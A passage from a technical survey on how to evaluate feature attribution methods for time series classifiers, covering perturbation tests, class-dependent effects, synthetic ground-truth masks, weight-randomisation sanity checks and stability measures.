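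No constant in the grid worked everywhere. On FordA and FordB, 0.5 often gave the best class-adjusted scores, but with InceptionTime and occlusion it scored only 0.002 on FordA, compared with 0.039 on FordB and 0.047 on Wafer. Negative constants generally gave negative scores, as low as −0.42 for occlusion on Wafer with a constant of −1.5. So for InceptionTime with occlusion, no constant in the grid gave a useful test of both classes on FordA.

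These experiments show the difference between classes but don't isolate its cause. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) investigates the cause with synthetic data. Baer and colleagues recommend reporting results by class and testing each series with several replacement strategies that push the prediction towards different classes.

### Damage from strange inputs

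A network's output can also change because the altered series is unlike anything in its training data. If 50 scattered zeros interrupt a smooth curve and the probability of "abnormal" falls from 0.93 to 0.40, the fall alone doesn't show whether the zeros removed the fault or the network responded erratically to a kind of jagged recording absent from its training data.

The degradation score only partly solves this, because the two altered series may not be equally distorted. Replacing large peaks with zeros distorts a series far more than replacing points that were already near zero, so an attribution that ranks peaks highest can score well even if the network's classification didn't depend on them.

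Researchers have proposed several remedies, which differ in what they ask the tester to give up.

**Retraining.** In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester overwrites the top-ranked points in both the training and test sets, trains a new network on the altered data and measures how much worse it performs than the original. Because the new network is trained on overwritten series, they are no longer outside its training distribution.

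However, the new network isn't the one the attribution was meant to explain. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, argue that it may use different features, because networks can be expected to learn similar things only from data with the same distribution. Suppose faulty engines knock twice, and the original network uses only the first knock. A correct attribution highlights that knock, the tester overwrites it, and the new network learns to use the second one. Accuracy hardly falls, so the correct attribution looks bad. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the class remains in the data, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether the attribution is correct for the original network. It also takes a lot of computation, since testing five attribution methods at ten levels of overwriting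 requires training 50 new networks, before any repeats.

In their InterpretTime framework, Turbé and colleagues instead prepare the original network for the test by replacing parts of its training data with noise. In each training batch, they replace a random share of the points, between 0% and 80%, in blocks of one to seven points, with values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The test then overwrites the highest-ranked points with the same kind of noise.

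To score an attribution, they express the fall in the predicted class's probability as a share of its original value, so a fall from 0.93 to 0.30 counts as 0.68. They plot this against the share of points overwritten and take the area under the curve. These are the areas for FordA, where higher is better:

| Ranking | Recurrent network (LSTM) | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
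| Shapley value sampling | 0.380 | 0.499 | 0.650 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.364 | 0.485 | 0.438 |
| DeepLIFTSHAP | 0.296 | 0.487 | 0.330 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.207 | 0.247 | 0.272 |
| Random | 0.181 | 0.214 | 0.248 |

Shapley value sampling, which estimates Shapley values from random orderings of the points, did best overall but needed the most computation. KernelSHAP barely beat the random ranking. Šimić and colleagues found much the same with a different test.

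A second measure combines this area, A, with the area B for overwriting the lowest-ranked points first. Wei and colleagues print it as A(1 − B) / (A + 1 − B), which is half the harmonic mean of A and 1 − B. A perfect score is therefore 0.5, not 1, and the highest score that Turbé and colleagues report is 0.303.

Training with noise should also reduce class-dependent effects, because noise then appears in series from both classes and the network is unlikely to associate it with either one. If most of a recording is noise and no knock is audible, the noise may be hiding one, so a well-trained network should become uncertain instead of confidently predicting "normal". But the published scores pool the classes, so they don't show whether this happens.

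A drop in score can still come from a shift in the distribution after training with noise, although Turbé and colleagues conclude that it cannot. They train the classifier with short blocks of noise at random positions, but the test places noise wherever the attribution is high. For a method that scores whole segments, the test can replace long unbroken stretches with noise, which rarely happened in training. Their claim to avoid retraining also holds only if the developer planned the test before training the classifier. Someone who wants to explain an existing classifier would have to train it again, and would then be explaining a different model.

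Training with noise can also make a classifier less accurate. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) tested a ResNet and three classifiers that aren't deep networks: MiniRocket, QUANT and a random forest. In their preliminary results, training with noise lowered the accuracy of those three, though they don't say by how much. They therefore left out the noise and concluded that InterpretTime may be limited to deep networks.

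**Realistic replacements.** Another option is to overwrite points with values that could plausibly occur there. Papadeas and colleagues use a measure called AUC Difference, which takes replacement values from the opposite class. The tester calculates the average training series of each class and picks the one to which the classifier gives the lowest probability for the original prediction. The test then runs in two directions:

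1. Deletion starts with the original series and overwrites its top-ranked points with values from the opposite class. A good attribution makes the probability fall quickly.
2. Insertion starts with the opposite-class series and restores the original values in the same order. A good attribution makes the probability rise quickly.

The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. Ideally, a normal series moves towards "abnormal" and an abnormal one towards "normal", which would remove the asymmetry caused by a fixed replacement value.

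Replacing values with the average of the other class won't work on FordA. The engine recordings start at different points in the engine's cycle, so their peaks and troughs cancel out when averaged. Schlegel and Keim note that the averages at each time point converge to zero on this dataset. Both class averages are then nearly the same flat line, and using them is almost the same as overwriting with zeros. Using a real series from the other class would avoid this, but splicing two recordings together creates jumps that neither contained.

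A model can also learn what to put in place of the missing points. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) argues for learned replacements over fixed ones such as a blur, because distant parts of a series can depend on each other. The paper uses them to compute attributions, but the same reasoning applies to testing attributions. However, learned replacements require a second model, which can also make mistakes. If it replaces a removed knock with another convincing knock, the classifier still predicts "abnormal", and a correct attribution seems to have failed the test.

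Papadeas and colleagues used four replacement strategies in the InterpretTime test, based on random noise and on global or local means, instead of training with noise. They studied how SHAP scores for segments of a time series depend on how the series is divided and on the background, the baseline that replaces missing segments. They compared eight ways of dividing the series on five datasets.

These choices usually made little difference. Equal-length segments did at least as well as most of the more elaborate alternatives, and the number of segments mattered more than the method of finding them. When segments were uneven, dividing each segment's score by its length improved the results, which suits a test that counts overwritten points. A segment of 100 points with a score of 0.5 contributes 0.005 per point, whereas a segment of 10 points with a score of 0.2 contributes 0.02, so the test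 should overwrite the shorter one first.

The exceptions show why using a single replacement value is risky. For MiniRocket on recordings of a weightlifting exercise, SHAP scored better with an all-zero background under two of the four strategies and with the average training series under the other two. On GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, the zero background scored better under InterpretTime and the average one under AUC Difference. In one example with the average background, the classifier's accuracy fell slightly and then rose again as the test overwrote more of the data. The test assumes that accuracy keeps falling, so this pattern left the attribution with a score near zero. The two measures also treat negative scores differently, so the replacement value may not explain the whole disagreement.

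Averaging over strategies helps only if the strategies have different weaknesses. If the classifier tends to classify flat lines as "normal", averaging over zero, the series mean and the dataset mean doesn't remove the bias, because the three values are nearly equal in standardised data. Pushing each class in both directions isn't always enough either. For the threshold classifier, overwriting with 3 flips the normal recordings at the first point under every ranking, so the test can't distinguish the rankings on those recordings.

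### What an average hides about single series

An attribution method can do well on average even if it fails on many series. In Wei and colleagues' DeepSHAP example, overwriting the top 15% of points reduced the classifier's score by 66% on average, but barely changed it for some series. A doctor who wants to know why a network flagged one patient's heart trace can't tell from the average whether the method worked for that trace.

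Wei and colleagues therefore plot the distribution of the drops over all series and summarise its shape with two statistics. Skewness is negative if most drops are large and a few are small, which is the desired result. Kurtosis is high if most drops are close together. Wei and colleagues call a method robust if it identifies the important points consistently across series, not if it is stable under small perturbations.

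Wei and colleagues tested six attribution methods with three kinds of network on 20 public datasets, including FordA, Wafer and ElectricDevices. DeepSHAP was the most consistent for convolutional networks, and Shapley value sampling for recurrent networks and Transformers. The methods with the best averages were usually also the most consistent. Kurtosis can be misleading on its own. For example, KernelSHAP got an excellent kurtosis score for the convolutional network on synthetic data because nearly all its drops were close to zero. The researchers therefore recommend checking the average first.

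Inconsistent drops can come partly from the classifier rather than the attribution method. When Wei and colleagues trained a Transformer so that its probabilities reflected how far each synthetic series lay from the class boundary, the drops became more consistent, but the comparison between attribution methods came out the same.

Class-dependent effects could cause another part. If one class always responds to the replacement value and the other never does, half the drops are near 1 and half near 0. Wei and colleagues take such a two-peaked distribution to mean that the method captures the relevant information in some series but misses it in others. But with the threshold classifier, a perfect attribution would produce the same two peaks. Wei and colleagues pool the classes in their plots, so colouring each series by its predicted class would be a simple way to tell the two explanations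 apart.

### Why the test may favour occlusion

When perturbation analysis uses the same replacement value as occlusion, it partly repeats the measurement that produced occlusion's scores. This gives occlusion an advantage over methods based on other definitions of importance.

A linear model shows how this works. Let the output be x₁ + 2x₂, with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. Occlusion with zeros gives the scores 3 and 2, so it ranks the first point higher. The result of the test depends on the replacement value:

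| Replacement value | Fall after overwriting x₁ | Fall after overwriting x₂ | Point that matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | x₁ |
| −2 | 5 | 6 | x₂ |

Occlusion's ranking is correct when the replacement value is zero and wrong when it is −2, although the model and the series haven't changed. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores as occlusion in this model, so the same is true of its ranking. Saliency gives scores of 1 and 2, a ranking that is wrong for zero and correct for −2.

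Baer and colleagues' results on Wafer look like this example, since occlusion and Integrated Gradients scored highest when the replacement value was zero and lowest when it was Gaussian noise. But a shared replacement value can't fully explain occlusion's success, because with InceptionTime it also had the highest average score under Gaussian noise on FordA and FordB. Occlusion may also benefit because it measures the effect of large changes, as the test does, whereas saliency measures the effect of tiny ones.

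A fairer comparison would include at least one replacement value that none of the attribution methods uses as its baseline, and would report the results for each value separately. If occlusion performs best only when the test uses zeros, its scores still correctly reflect the effect of setting those points to zero. That effect may be of little interest to a mechanic with a standardised engine recording, because zero is the average level of the signal.

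## Checking the tests on synthetic data with known answers

When occlusion gets a low degradation score on an engine recording, researchers can't check directly whether it picked the wrong time points, because they don't know which ones are right. They can check this on synthetic data by planting a pattern at a known place in random noise, training a classifier on these series and seeing whether the attribution highlights that place. They can then run perturbation analysis on the same attributions and see whether the two checks agree.

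Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, a software package for making such data, builds each series as a sum:

x = n + f

Here n is a background signal, such as random noise, and f is the pattern, which is zero outside a chosen window. The package records the window as a mask, a list with a 1 at every time point inside the window and a 0 elsewhere. The window can move at random from one series to the next, so the network can't use its position as a clue. Ismail and colleagues and Höllig and colleagues added boxes of raised or lowered values in much the same way.

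As Baer spells out, the check assumes that an accurate classifier probably uses the pattern if nothing else distinguishes the classes. This reasoning fails if the synthetic data contain another clue, such as a difference in overall variance between the classes.

### Scoring an attribution against the mask

The tester ranks the points by attribution score and goes down the ranking, calculating precision (the share of points so far that lie in the planted window) and recall (the share of the window's points found so far) at each step.

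Take a series of ten points with a pattern at points 4, 5 and 6, and an attribution that ranks points 5, 4, 9 and 6 highest:

| Highlighted points | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 5, 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 5, 4, 9 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5, 4, 9, 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Plotting precision against recall gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC-PR) is 0.90 here. A perfect ranking gets 1. A random ranking gets roughly the share of the series that the pattern fills, called the prevalence, which is 0.30 in this example. The corrected score therefore measures the improvement over chance:

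AUC-PR′ = (AUC-PR − prevalence) / (1 − prevalence)

For the example, this is (0.90 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.86. A random ranking now scores about 0, however long the pattern is.

The corrected score still depends on how much of the series the pattern fills, except at the two ends of the scale. Suppose attribution scores are normally distributed for both planted points and other points, with a mean one standard deviation higher for planted points. The corrected score is about 0.33 if the pattern fills a fifth of the series and 0.46 if it fills two fifths, although the attribution separates the two groups equally well. A comparison of classes with different pattern lengths should also include the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on how much of the series the pattern fills.

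### Two checks, opposite answers

*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer and colleagues, June 2025) uses synthetic data to follow up the group's earlier work on class-dependent effects in real data. Each series had 150 time steps of Gaussian noise plus one of four patterns: a level shift (a rise by a constant amount), a bell-shaped pulse, a sine wave with a period of ten steps, or a trend rising steadily from zero.

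Both classes contained the same kind of pattern and differed only in its amplitude or its length. In the amplitude datasets, the pattern lasted 60 steps and had an amplitude of 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1. In the length datasets, the amplitude was always 2, and the pattern lasted 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1. There was one amplitude dataset and one length dataset for each of four kinds of pattern, making eight in total. Each dataset had 1,000 training series, 300 validation series and 300 test series, split evenly between the classes.

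The researchers trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on each dataset. Accuracy was at least 0.90 except for InceptionTime on the amplitude-pulse data, where it was 0.72. They explained every test prediction with saliency, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, then scored the attributions using the corrected area and the degradation score. For the degradation score, they overwrote one time step at a time with zero or Gaussian noise until they had replaced as many steps as the pattern contained.

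These are the corrected areas, averaged here over both networks and all three methods:

| Pattern | Amplitude contrast, class 0 | Amplitude contrast, class 1 | Length contrast, class 0 | Length contrast, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Pulse | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Sine wave | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Trend | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The attributions matched the planted window better for class 1 than for class 0 in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. In most of the datasets, then, the two measures point to opposite conclusions about which class had the better explanations.

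The measures were also poorly correlated on individual series. Baer and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between them for each series, then averaged by dataset and class. The averages ran from −0.18, for class 0 of the amplitude-sine data, to 0.291, for class 1 of the length-sine data. Each correlation presumably compares scores across combinations of network, method and replacement value, of which there are only 12. If so, a low value means that the two measures rank those combinations differently for a given series, but it is weak evidence of whether they agree on which series have good explanations.

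The averages conceal a large difference between the networks. These are results for the amplitude-sine data, where both classified at least 99.7% of the test series correctly. The degradation scores are for replacement with Gaussian noise:

| Network and method | Corrected area, class 0 | Corrected area, class 1 | Degradation score, class 0 | Degradation score, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, Integrated Gradients | 0.170 | 0.262 | 0.551 | −0.072 |
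| ResNet, occlusion | 0.308 | 0.681 | 0.334 | 0.229 |
| InceptionTime, Integrated Gradients | 0.256 | 0.645 | 0.383 | 0.412 |
| InceptionTime, occlusion | 0.219 | 0.681 | 0.261 | 0.434 |

The two measures contradict each other for ResNet but agree for InceptionTime, where the average degradation score was also higher for class 1 on the amplitude-trend, length-pulse and length-sine data. The main reversal therefore comes mostly from ResNet, which weakens any general claim that the two measures conflict.

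### What could explain the disagreement

One explanation, consistent with the ResNet results, is that perturbation analysis fails. If ResNet puts perturbed series in class 1 however they are perturbed, as the FordA networks seemed to do with class −1, the class 1 scores will be near zero even for a perfect attribution.

Another possible explanation is that perturbation analysis works and the mask is wrong. The degradation score depends on what the network uses, which may not be the whole planted window. ResNet's result for Integrated Gradients in class 0 supports this, because the attributions matched the planted window only a little better than chance, but overwriting the top-ranked points hurt the network's performance a lot.

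The mask is especially doubtful for class 0. A network can detect the strong sine wave and assign everything else to class 0, in which case the weak sine wave isn't evidence for anything. *CENDRe* (2026), a method for finding the patterns a time series model has learned, handles this by treating the absence of a pattern as a pattern of its own, and its synthetic datasets include separate masks for the regions where a pattern is missing. In the length datasets, both classes contain at least 30 steps of the pattern, so the evidence for class 0 may likewise be the quiet stretch where the pattern could have continued.

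Baer and colleagues also conclude that attribution methods really perform differently across classes, since class differences appeared in both measures. Such a difference can't explain the reversal by itself, because better attributions in class 1 should have raised both scores. The evidence for it is also weaker than it looks, because in the length datasets the class with the longer pattern has an advantage in the corrected area even if the attributions are equally good.

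In the amplitude datasets, the stronger pattern is easier to find even without a network. If we rank the time points of the amplitude level-shift data by their measured values, highest first, the expected corrected area is about 0.46 for class 0 and 0.82 for class 1. The best result for any network and method in the study was 0.435 for class 0 and 0.503 for class 1. A ranking that doesn't use the classifier therefore outscores every attribution method in the study, and its scores also differ sharply by class.

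Attribution methods may partly do the same thing. *Feature salience* (2026) trained image classifiers on data with no watermarks, watermarks linked to the class, or watermarks unrelated to it. Attributions depended more on how conspicuous the watermark was than on whether the classifier had learned to associate it with a class, and they resembled the output of simple edge detectors. If this also happens with time series, attributions will match the mask better in class 1 because the pattern stands out, not because they describe the network better there.

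*ShapeX* (2025) raises a similar objection to FreqShapes, a popular synthetic dataset whose planted segments rise far above the mean. Such data mainly test whether a method can find extreme values, but the informative waves in a heart trace may be no higher than their surroundings. Researchers still use FreqShapes, for example in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026). Ranking time points by height would be an easy control to add.

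### The level-shift puzzle

The length-level data were the exception in the table. Both networks classified every test series correctly, but in class 1 the attributions matched the planted window no better than chance.

Baer and colleagues suggest that a model may legitimately focus on a few markers, such as the points where the level changes. A network can measure a raised stretch by comparing the points on both sides of each edge and ignoring the middle. Suppose a correct attribution highlights the five points on each side of both edges and ranks the other 130 at random. Half of the 20 highlighted points lie outside the 60-point window, and 50 of the points inside it are ranked at random, so the corrected area is only about 0.06.

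This explains a low corrected area, but it also predicts a high degradation score, because overwriting the edges should confuse the network. However, the published scores for class 1 with Gaussian noise are only between −0.14 and 0.03 across both networks and all three methods. Either the methods didn't find the edges, or the networks didn't rely on them.

Standardisation may have given the networks another clue. The researchers standardised every series before training. If they did this separately for each one, as their wording suggests, the longer level shift pulls the mean up further and increases the standard deviation. The expected levels after standardising are:

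| | Class 0 (30 raised steps) | Class 1 (60 raised steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Background | −0.31 | −0.57 |
| Raised stretch | 1.25 | 0.86 |

Every stretch of background now carries information about the class, so a network could classify a series by averaging the background, without using the pattern. If it uses points throughout the series, overwriting them in any order will do similar damage, and both scores will be near zero, as they were. This is only a possible explanation, but it shows how easily an unintended clue can get into data that seem fully controlled.

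Standardising also affects the replacement values. Gaussian noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 matches the original background, but the standardised background in class 1 has a mean of −0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.71. If the researchers inserted the noise after standardising, it didn't match the background.

*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) avoids part of the problem in its synthetic benchmark for forecasting models by subtracting the mean from every planted pattern. The average of a series then contains no information about the pattern, although its variance still might.

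Two further experiments would help separate the explanations. The first runs perturbation analysis with the planted mask itself as the attribution. This involves no attribution method, so if class 1 still scores lower with ResNet, the cause must be the network or the replacement value.

The second alters the pattern directly, without a replacement value, which is possible because the tester knows the pattern exactly. In the amplitude datasets, subtracting half the pattern from a class 1 series before standardising turns it into a genuine class 0 series. Doubling the pattern in a class 0 series does the reverse. If the network responds correctly to these changes but not to overwriting, the replacement value is at fault. For level shifts, the tester can lower only the middle of the raised stretch, or turn its sharp edges into gentle slopes, and see which change affects the prediction. If neither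 does, the network is using something else.

### Truth about the data and truth about the model

A planted pattern is a known fact about the data, but an attribution is supposed to describe the model. Even a perfectly accurate model may use only part of the pattern or a different clue altogether. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes ground truth about the process that generated the labels from ground truth about the features that influence the model's prediction.

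Several models can make the same predictions for different reasons. Researchers call such a group a Rashomon set. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that comparing explanations with one ideal answer hides the differences between these models. Suppose two networks detect a level shift equally accurately, but one uses its edges and the other uses its middle. Their correct attributions differ, even though both are compared with the same ground-truth mask.

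The mask is still useful for catching attributions that wrongly highlight the background. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a study of image classifiers, points out that this is definitely an error if the background can't help to predict the class. Leaving out half the pattern isn't necessarily an error, because the network may ignore that half. Precision among the few highest-ranked points is therefore safer evidence than recall. Precision can still mislead with edges and absent patterns, where the informative points can lie outside the window.

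### Benchmarks that check what the model uses

A few recent studies try to establish what the network uses before they judge the attribution. In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) added a spike at the first time point of every training series in one class and left the test series unchanged. On the two-class GunPoint dataset, a ResNet's test accuracy fell from 90% to 49%, which is direct evidence that the network depended on the spike. The effect was clear in 24 of the 40 datasets they tried.

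They then averaged the gradient at each time point over all the training series in a class and divided the largest average by the sum of the averages. On GunPoint, this share rose from 0.036 to 0.218 for the class with the spike. With a threshold of 0.15, the method identified the affected class in 19 of the 24 datasets and raised no false alarms for networks trained on the original data. But it also flagged the class without the spike in four of the datasets with planted spikes.

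So gradients can reveal a feature that a network is known to use, but a spike is about as obvious as a feature can be. The result also concerns averages over a whole class, and the score doesn't measure whether the largest gradient is at the right time point, so an attribution for a single series could still miss the spike.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead measure importance on the trained model. They start with computer-generated birds made of parts such as wings, feet and a tail, reduce each bird to a silhouette and record the distance from its centre to each point on its outline. These distances form a time series of up to 1,251 steps. To measure how much the wings matter, they remove the wings from the picture, trace the outline again and record how far the classifier's output falls. The method is designed to include incomplete birds in the training data, so that the altered series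 aren't out-of-distribution inputs.

They compared attributions with these measurements in two ways. Similarity is 1 if the two distributions of importance are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The other measure, a version of the area under the ROC curve, is 0.5 for a random ranking. RISE masks random stretches of the series and averages the resulting outputs, and T-SHAP calculates SHAP scores for windows:

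| Method | Similarity | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.522 | 0.709 |
| LIME | 0.442 | 0.646 |
| T-SHAP, windows | 0.424 | 0.490 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.007 | 0.500 |

No method came close to the correct answer. The classifier was mediocre, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.63. This matters less than it would with a planted mask, because the measurements describe what the model does, including its mistakes.

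These measurements are also a definition of importance, and they suit some methods better than others. RISE hides parts of the input and measures the effect on the output, which is close to how the researchers produced the correct answer. Like occlusion, the measurements underrate parts that carry the same information as each other. They also give every time step in a body part the same importance, while KernelSHAP scored each step separately, which may explain some of its failure. Removing a wing can also shorten the outline and move later points to earlier positions, even though the researchers measure all distances from the same centre.

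The most certain way to know how a model reaches its outputs is to build it by hand. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) argue in *XAI-Units* that ground truth from synthetic data is trustworthy only if the tester pairs the data with such a model. Each small neural network in their benchmark has hand-set weights and isolates one kind of behaviour, such as one feature cancelling another. The benchmark covers tables, images and text, but not time series.

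The closest equivalent for time series is older and concerns regression, not classification. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021), which introduced Dynamask, used a formula as its model, the sum of the squares of a few chosen cells in a grid of 50 channels and 50 time steps. All five attribution methods had an area under the precision curve of 0.99 or 1.00, so they hardly ever highlighted a cell that the formula ignored. On a recurrent network trained for a different task, the areas for nine methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.88. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) reused the formula-based design.

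The two tasks are too different for the gap to show how much of the difficulty comes from training. A hand-built classifier for the level-shift data would be a better test. Its first layer could compare the average of five points with the average of the next five, so that it responded only to edges, and its second could measure the time between edges. The correct attribution would then be known to lie at the edges. If perturbation analysis still gave that attribution a low score in one class, the cause could not be the attribution method or an unknown shortcut.

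## What a stable attribution does and does not show

An attribution method can be very stable without using the classifier at all. A user therefore can't conclude that an attribution is trustworthy just because it hardly changes when the engine recording hardly changes.

### Stable methods that ignore the classifier

A method that returns the same 500 scores for every recording, such as scores that peak in the middle of the series, explains nothing, but no real attribution method can be more stable. Its max-sensitivity and local Lipschitz estimate are both 0, and its attributions before and after any perturbation have a correlation of 1.

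An attribution method can be stable without using the classifier at all. Suppose a method scores each time point by its distance from zero, so it only traces the peaks and troughs of the input. The scores can never change by more than the input does, so the local Lipschitz estimate is at most 1. For a standardised recording with normally distributed measurements, the average Spearman correlation over the five noise levels that Zhang and colleagues used would be about 0.99, roughly what their own method scored. This method can also get a positive degradation score when zeros replace the top-ranked points, so it could pass both of the usual tests.

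An unstable attribution can still be faithful, because a faithful attribution has to change when the model starts relying on different parts of the input. Saliency, for example, changes when the two-peak model switches from one peak to the other. Löffler and colleagues therefore count low stability against an attribution method only if the classifier's predictions are robust.

A stable attribution also doesn't show that the prediction is right. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) found that an attribution can stay plausible while the prediction is wrong, so its stability is weak evidence about the decision.

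### Scrambling the network's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a direct way to catch methods that ignore the classifier. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers should change the attribution. For the engine recording, the check has four steps:

1. Compute the attribution for "abnormal" with the trained network.
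2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random values and compute the attribution for the same class again.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. After each replacement, compare the new attribution with the original one.

A high correlation is a good result in a small-perturbation test but a bad one when the weights have been randomised. A variant of the check randomises one layer at a time, leaving the others intact, to show which layers the attribution depends on. Another variant shuffles the training labels instead of randomising the weights. The tester trains a second network until it has memorised the shuffled labels, then compares its attributions with those of the original network.

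Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight check on image classifiers, including a large network that they randomised in 17 stages. Saliency and GradCAM maps changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM hardly changed, even when no trained weights were left. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no model or training data.

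A calculation in the paper suggests why an untrained network can highlight edges. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a point depends only on which ReLU units near it are active. Where the input is even, the same units are active throughout, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient. The same reasoning applies to a time series with a sudden change of level, so an attribution that highlights the change may reflect the network's design rather than its training.

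Whether Integrated Gradients passed the check depended on whether the scores kept their signs. With signed scores, the rank correlation with the original attribution fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, it stayed much higher, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages. This similarity remained because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) contains the input and does not depend on the weights. To confirm this, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied one input by two unrelated sets of random numbers and found that the input's structure dominated both products. Sarpong and Commey list Integrated Gradients as passing the check but omit that the result depends on the signs. Many heat maps show only absolute values, so a study should run the check on the scores as users will see them.

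Neither outcome of the check is conclusive. A method that draws new random scores each time passes easily, which is why Sarpong and Commey call the check necessary but not sufficient. A correct method can also fail. Suppose a series is exactly zero except for one burst. Occlusion with zeros gives every point outside the burst a score of zero, whatever the network, because replacing zero with zero changes nothing. The attributions of the trained and random networks will then both correctly highlight the burst. Löffler and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yona and Greenfeld that found that the check's results depend on the distribution of the data. A tester can allow for this by also running the peak-tracing method. If the random network's attribution resembles the input's peaks as closely as the trained network's does, the input accounts for much of the similarity between the two attributions.

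### Six measures and no overall winner

Löffler and colleagues brought the weight check to time series in 2022, as one of six measures:

| Measure | Good result |
|---|---|
| Sanity | the attribution changes when the weights become random |
| Faithfulness | overwriting the top-ranked points lowers the predicted class's probability |
| Inter-class sensitivity | attributions for the most and least likely classes differ |
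| Robustness | the attribution hardly changes under small input changes |
| Intra-class stability | recordings of the same class get similar attributions |
| Localisation | high scores fall inside the stretch that a person has labelled |

The study applied the first five measures to nine attribution methods, using two convolutional networks and six classification datasets, including FordA, FordB and ElectricDevices. It tested localisation on recordings from an electric screwdriver, in which every time step has a label. No method did well on every measure.

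The results for sanity and robustness show how little one says about the other:

| Method | After the weights become random | Under small input changes |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | changes | less stable |
| LIME | changes | less stable |
| KernelSHAP | changes | fairly stable |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | often similar | fairly stable |
| Guided GradCAM | often similar | fairly stable |

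Selecting methods by stability alone would keep two that often produce similar attributions for a trained and a random network. KernelSHAP passes both the stability and random-network tests, but it did poorly on faithfulness for FordB. Mercier and colleagues, however, found it among the least stable methods on FordA. The stability results may differ because Löffler and colleagues divided each series into 50 features and drew 1,000 samples, which leaves far less sampling noise than estimating a separate score for each of 500 points.

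Testing inter-class sensitivity also detects methods that ignore the classifier, and it takes much less computation than randomising a network layer by layer. The tester computes attributions for both "normal" and "abnormal" on the same input. A constant or peak-tracing method returns the same scores for both. With two classes, signed scores should nearly reverse, because evidence for one class is evidence against the other. Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation gave similar attributions for both classes across all the datasets. But unsigned scores can match even when a method does depend on the classifier, for example if the height of one peak decides between the classes.

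A method that gives every input the same attribution gets a perfect score for intra-class stability. Löffler and colleagues warn that the score is meaningful only for attributions already known to be faithful.

Löffler and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness and sanity first, then inter-class sensitivity and robustness, and their other two metrics last. For one network on FordB, they reject guided backpropagation, guided GradCAM and layer-wise relevance propagation for failing the sanity check, KernelSHAP for poor faithfulness, and Integrated Gradients for low inter-class sensitivity. They keep saliency and LIME, two of the three methods with low average robustness in the study. This selection isn't secure, because random attributions scored 0.57 on faithfulness for the same network, high enough for them to doubt the other methods' scores. LIME also did poorly in later tests by Šimić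 and colleagues, though they drew few samples.

Training choices changed the results too. Löffler and colleagues trained networks on FordA with different forms of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Accuracy stayed within about 1% in most cases, but faithfulness scores differed strongly. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave better scores when the test overwrote single points. Penalising large weights gave better scores on the Ford datasets when the test overwrote a connected stretch. A ranking of attribution methods for one network therefore may not hold for another, even if the two are equally accurate.

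### When attribution methods disagree

Sarpong and Commey report a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a short list of reasonable properties, so some disagreement is unavoidable. They suggest investigating it in four steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output (the probability or the score before conversion) and score the same units (single points or segments).
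2. Compare their baselines and what each treats as a missing measurement.
3. Rerun each method with many more samples or integration steps to find its approximation error.
4. Call the disagreement substantive only if everything in the first three steps matches.

Most reported disagreements fail at the second step. Saliency measures the effect of a tiny change, while KernelSHAP measures the effect of removing measurements, so we shouldn't expect them always to agree. The choice between them depends on what the user wants to know. A mechanic who wants to know whether slight sensor drift could change the classification needs saliency, while one who wants to know which part of the recording led to it needs something closer to KernelSHAP.

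Agreement between methods can be just as misleading, because they can share a flaw. Adebayo and colleagues note that the product of gradient and input, DeepLIFT and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation are equivalent for ReLU networks without bias terms, if the baseline is zero. In that case, all three highlighting the same knock counts as only one piece of evidence. LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on the classifier's output for partly masked recordings. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues in which a model behaved unusually on such inputs, so neither method revealed its real behaviour.

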